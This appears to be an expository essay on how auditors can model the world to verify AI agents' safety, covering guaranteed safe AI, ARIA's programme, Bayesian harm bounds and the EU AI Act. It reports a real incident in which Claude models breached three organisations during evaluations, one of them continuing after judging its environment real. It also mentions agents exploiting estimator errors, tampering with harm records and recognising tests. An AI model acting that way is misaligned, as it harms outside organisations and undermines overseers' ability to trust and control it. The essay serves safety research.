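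*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a world model for general-purpose AI agents has to cover the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one. It also argues that engineers should build the model from symbolic AI or conventional software, because they could not prove much about a neural network. These requirements are hard to meet together, since the programs that best imitate human conversation are neural networks. A neural simulator could generate realistic replies from customers and subcontractors, but Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe to rely on. Errors in observation, memory or evaluation can still lead to an unsafe decision, and these errors can persist when the system updates on the results.

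### Test environments, threat models and safety cases

Evaluators give the agent tasks in a test environment made up of computers, files and simulated correspondents. This is effectively an environment model. The software determines what follows from each action, the list of tasks determines where the agent starts, and a scoring rule determines the penalty. Evaluators can therefore count failures and apply the same statistics as in any other simulation.

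However, a test environment doesn't show how often each situation arises in real use. Suppose the agent leaks customer data in none of 500 routine tasks and in five of 100 tasks where somebody tries to trick it. Its failure rate in the test is 0.83%. Leaving sampling error aside, the rate in real use would be 0.05% if one task in 100 involves a trick, and 2.5% if half of them do. Whether the agent meets a bound of 0.5% therefore depends on the share of real tasks that involve a trick, which the evaluators have to get from a source other than the test.

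A *threat model*, a written account of who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources, supplies part of what is missing. It resembles an uncertainty set because evaluators want the agent to stay safe against every attacker it describes, but it usually gives no probabilities. A safety case adds assumptions in words, for example that the agent cannot reach the internet or that a person reviews every large payment. An auditor can ask for evidence for each assumption, but this is still a review of the developer's model, and the auditor may overlook a hazard that the model omits.

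Dalrymple and colleagues consider tests of this kind inadequate for highly capable systems. They note that OpenAI and others evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Any conclusion from tests also depends on real inputs resembling the test inputs, which is doubtful if somebody is trying to break the system or the system can recognise a test.

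In July 2026 a much simpler assumption, that the test machines were cut off from the internet, turned out to be false. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during evaluations run by an outside firm, Irregular. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. Anthropic found the incidents in a review of 141,006 runs.

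The evaluators implicitly assumed that the probability of affecting a real organisation was zero, so a monitor on the network connection could have raised the alarm at the first observation that contradicted this. The earliest incidents dated back to April, as Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* reports, but Anthropic identified them only on 24 July. Anthropic said that most of the models had acted under a "false belief about whether the environment was real". In one case, however, a model continued after concluding that its environment was probably real, while a research model stopped once it recognised this.

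The evaluator, Irregular, was a separate company from Anthropic, but that did not help because both relied on the same false assumption. An auditor of agents therefore has to check the test environment by trying the connection from inside before each run and monitoring it during the run. The number of incidents can't be used to estimate an accident rate for Claude in ordinary use, because the models in these exercises had instructions to break into systems.

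### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan for filling the gap is *guaranteed safe AI*, a framework from Dalrymple and colleagues that splits a safety guarantee into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model has to cover every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err toward including too many possibilities rather than too few. The verifier then produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure, which other parties can check. The AI's outputs take effect only after passing the verifier.

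Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. An outside auditor could do rather different things at each level:

| Level | World model | What an outside auditor could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | Only test the system |
| 1 | A simulator that a machine has learned and nobody can read | Run it and compare its predictions with data |
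| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, tested against models that people have made | Read samples and add further tests |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have audited in full | Challenge each assumption |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws | Check the proof |
| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world | Check the system's behaviour alone |

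Level 5 can suit modest requirements, although it sounds like the hardest level. "The agent never orders a payment above £1,000" is about the agent's outputs, so one can prove it without knowing anything about the recipients. Proving that the agent never bankrupts a customer requires a model of the customers.

Who writes the world model depends on the system. Engineers can write it by hand for aircraft controllers and other systems whose surroundings they know or control, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to give the best understanding of the assumptions. They doubt that hand-written models can be accurate enough for systems that deal directly with people, economies or ecosystems. For those systems, a language model could write the world model as a readable program for experts to check, or a neural network could learn a distribution of possible models from data.

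The framework leaves it to the regulator to challenge the developer's assumptions. But if the world model is a readable program, an auditor could change a disputed assumption and ask for a new proof. That would come close to checking against a second model, with much less work than writing one from scratch.

For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues propose *nondeterminism*. The model lists what each person might do, without probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe whichever of these they do. Suppose the firm's agent always recommends the slow road, but the driver decides which road to take. If the auditor's model allows drivers to do anything, in the worst case they all take the fast road, the accident rate is 1%, and the agent fails. If the auditor has good evidence that drivers ignore the advice on at most 4/9 of trips, the worst-case rate is exactly 0.5%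 and the agent passes. The proof takes one line in either case. Finding evidence for the 4/9 limit is harder, because it is a claim about people that a theorem prover cannot establish.

The framework also allows for a chance of model error at each step, so its guarantees weaken over long runs, as they do for simpler controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. This works well for a power grid, where problems appear quickly, but less well for an agent that sends an email today that may cause harm in six months.

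### ARIA changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, has been trying to put these ideas into practice since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, a lead author of the framework. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a component that checks its outputs against a world model.

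In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple explained why the programme had dropped one of its main parts. The programme had been about to choose a team to develop specialised AI systems that could use its modelling and proof tools. But each leading general model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive soon anyway. Dalrymple thought the programme would probably have selected no team. It decided to put its effort into the tools.

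In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives the sum involved as £18 million. Ammann also writes that the programme turned to making society more resilient, focusing first on cybersecurity, partly because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme plans to finish at the end of 2027.

Neither document gives the difficulty of modelling society as a reason for the change, so the change is not evidence that world models have failed. But the programme has moved towards systems whose rules people wrote, and there is good evidence that verification works for these. Ammann cites an earlier US military research programme in which formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attack by testers, even on a helicopter with a crew. For fields such as epidemiology and macroeconomics, the thesis aims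 for models that are easier to inspect and combine, not for certified autonomy, and suggests that verification may have to establish consistency instead of correctness. An inspectable model would still help an auditor, although a model of an economy can be consistent and wrong.

The revised thesis also takes up a problem that any outside auditor will have. A regulator who accepts a developer's proof needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in use. And as AI produces longer proofs, errors become more likely to lie in the specification and the assumptions, so Ammann wants tools that show human reviewers hidden assumptions and counterexamples. These tools could be as useful to an auditor who writes a model as to one who reviews somebody else's.

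Verified software might also prevent some failures like the one in July 2026. According to ARIA, a formally verified firewall was a leading candidate for the programme's demonstration. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes proofs that an agent can operate only within approved systems, but acknowledges that verification cannot remove every risk. A proof about a firewall would not have helped if the evaluators had misconfigured it. They would have needed a proof, or at least an automatic check, that the installed network had no route to the internet.

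### Bounding harm over many models

If nobody can write one good model, perhaps an AI can reason over many plausible ones. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions can understate the danger if the correct member is in the minority. It is safer to block an action whenever any sufficiently plausible member predicts too much harm.

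To make this precise, give each theory a prior probability and update it by Bayes' rule on the data $D$. Number the theories from the most probable to the least, and keep theory $n$ if it has at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it:

$$I_\alpha=\Big\{n:\ P(n\mid D)\ \ge\ \alpha\sum_{m\le n}P(m\mid D)\Big\}$$

Let $P(i^*)$ be the prior probability of the true theory $i^*$. The main bound is that if $\alpha<\delta\,P(i^*)$, then with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, at every time and for every action,

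$$\Pr(\text{harm}\mid i^*)\ \le\ \max_{i\in I_\alpha}\Pr(\text{harm}\mid i)$$

The proof uses the same idea as the certificates and the accident monitor. One divided by the true theory's current probability is a supermartingale, so the chance that this probability ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior value is at most $\delta$. Until that happens, the probability is above $\alpha$ and the true theory stays in the set. The data need not be independent, so the bound also covers an agent whose choices affect what it sees.

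For the fleet, suppose the accident rate on the fast road is 0.1%, 1% or 3%, the slow road's rate is known to be 0.1%, and $\delta$ is 5%. The least probable theory has a prior of 10%, so $\alpha$ has to be below 0.5%, and we set it to 0.4%.

| Rate on the fast road | Prior probability | After 100 fast trips without an accident | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | 82.6% | 92.4% |
| 1% | 30% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
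| 3% | 10% | 0.72% | 0.04% |

After 100 trips without an accident, the three theories' average accident rate is about 0.27%, low enough to let every van take the fast road. But the 3% theory is still in the set, so the cautious rule allows just under 14% of trips on that road. After 200 trips without an accident, the 3% theory drops out and the rule allows 4/9 of trips, as before. If the true rate were 3%, the probability of 200 trips without an accident would be only about 0.2%.

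An auditor could use this method by choosing the prior, $\alpha$ and some of the data, even if a machine generated all the theories. The auditor would then control how much evidence it takes to dismiss a frightening possibility, which may be more realistic than writing a model of the world.

The bound requires the true theory to be among the candidates and to have a prior probability above zero. A set of theories rich enough to describe customers, markets and computer networks would be enormous, so the true theory might have a prior probability of one in a billion. With $\delta$ at 5%, $\alpha$ would then have to be below one in twenty billion, and almost any theory that predicts disaster and fits the data would remain in the set. The agent would be safe, but the check might block every action it proposed.

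The experiment by Bengio and colleagues already shows some of this. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 steps, with only 1,024 candidate reward rules, and the episode ended in an explosion if the reward at any step was too high. When $\alpha$ was close to zero, as the theorem requires, the guardrail rejected nearly every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, explosions were frequent. The theorem held, but with values in between, the guardrail had no clear practical advantage over simply averaging the theories, doing sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse.

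Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet know how to limit overcaution or how to compute the probabilities for large sets of theories. A neural network would have to estimate these probabilities, and an agent might learn to exploit the network's errors, as a policy can exploit an auditor's wrong rain figure. Accurate data also cannot distinguish a theory about when harm occurs from a theory about when somebody records harm, because the two make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate. If the agent could tamper with accident reports, the auditor would have to count the tampering itself as harm.

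### Can anybody model people and institutions?

The critics' main objection is that no sound model of human psychology or society exists. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues more generally that a proof relative to a world model only moves the safety problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put the effort into threat modelling, which asks directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

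Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and interpretable, and note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They therefore use nondeterminism to model people and reserve the strictest models for engineered parts such as sensors. A model is sound, in this sense, if it leaves out nothing that could really happen, so a sound model of people is easy to write if it allows them to do anything. It is unclear whether a model can rule out enough behaviour to approve a useful agent without also ruling out something that people will actually do. The driver example passed with the figure of 4/9 and failed without it, and there is no comparable figure for most of what a general-purpose agent does.

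They also argue that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks because the AI has to predict only the events its plan depends on, while a safety guarantee has to cover every route to harm. The AI's ability to predict may also lie in a neural network that no auditor can read.

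The two sides disagree less about narrow problems. Hatfield-Dodds ridicules a proposal by two other researchers that DNA synthesis machines should prove each sequence safe for humans, because biologists do not know what much of the human genome does. Dalrymple and colleagues include a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens among their simpler applications. Such a proof needs no theory of the human body if the prohibited sequences are on a list, but it gives no protection against dangerous sequences missing from that list.

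A different objection comes from logic. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no finite verifier, however much computing power it has, can confirm every acceptable behaviour once behaviours may be arbitrarily complex. The verifier will therefore fail to approve some acceptable behaviour, but if it is sound, it will still never approve anything unacceptable. Developers can reduce the problem by making agents submit their decisions in a restricted format that is easy to check.

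*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research priority, but says that they are still hard to construct and that a guarantee may cover only some modules of a system. A guarantee that covers only some modules is probably the best place for an auditor to begin. The delivery firm's agent can write anything in its emails, but it can move vans only through the booking system. If drivers follow their bookings, a shield on that system that lets a random 4/9 of trips use the fast road keeps the accident rate at or below 0.5% on the auditor's model, however the agent reasons. The auditor therefore needs to model the roads but not the agent's conversations. The shield does not check the emails or anything the agent could persuade a driver to do.

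### What the law allows

Few legal texts deal directly with the auditor's choice of model. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, using standardised protocols and tools, including adversarial testing. Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself, either to investigate systemic risks or because the developer's documents leave compliance unclear. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could enforce these rules from August 2026.

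Neither provision mentions an environment model, so the Commission's experts seem free to build their own test environment. But neither provision requires them to, and the Act sets no numerical limit on the harm a model may cause in that environment. The reference to standardised protocols could even make evaluations less independent, because if every developer and evaluator uses the same tests, they will also share the mistakes in them.

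An independent check also requires more than access to the model. An outside evaluator working inside an AI company may see far more than one who sends questions remotely, but may still have to use the company's test environment and list of threats. A contract or regulation meant to secure a second opinion on the environment should let the evaluator run the agent in an environment the evaluator chooses. It should also give the evaluator records of real use, which are needed to tell how often the tested situations occur.
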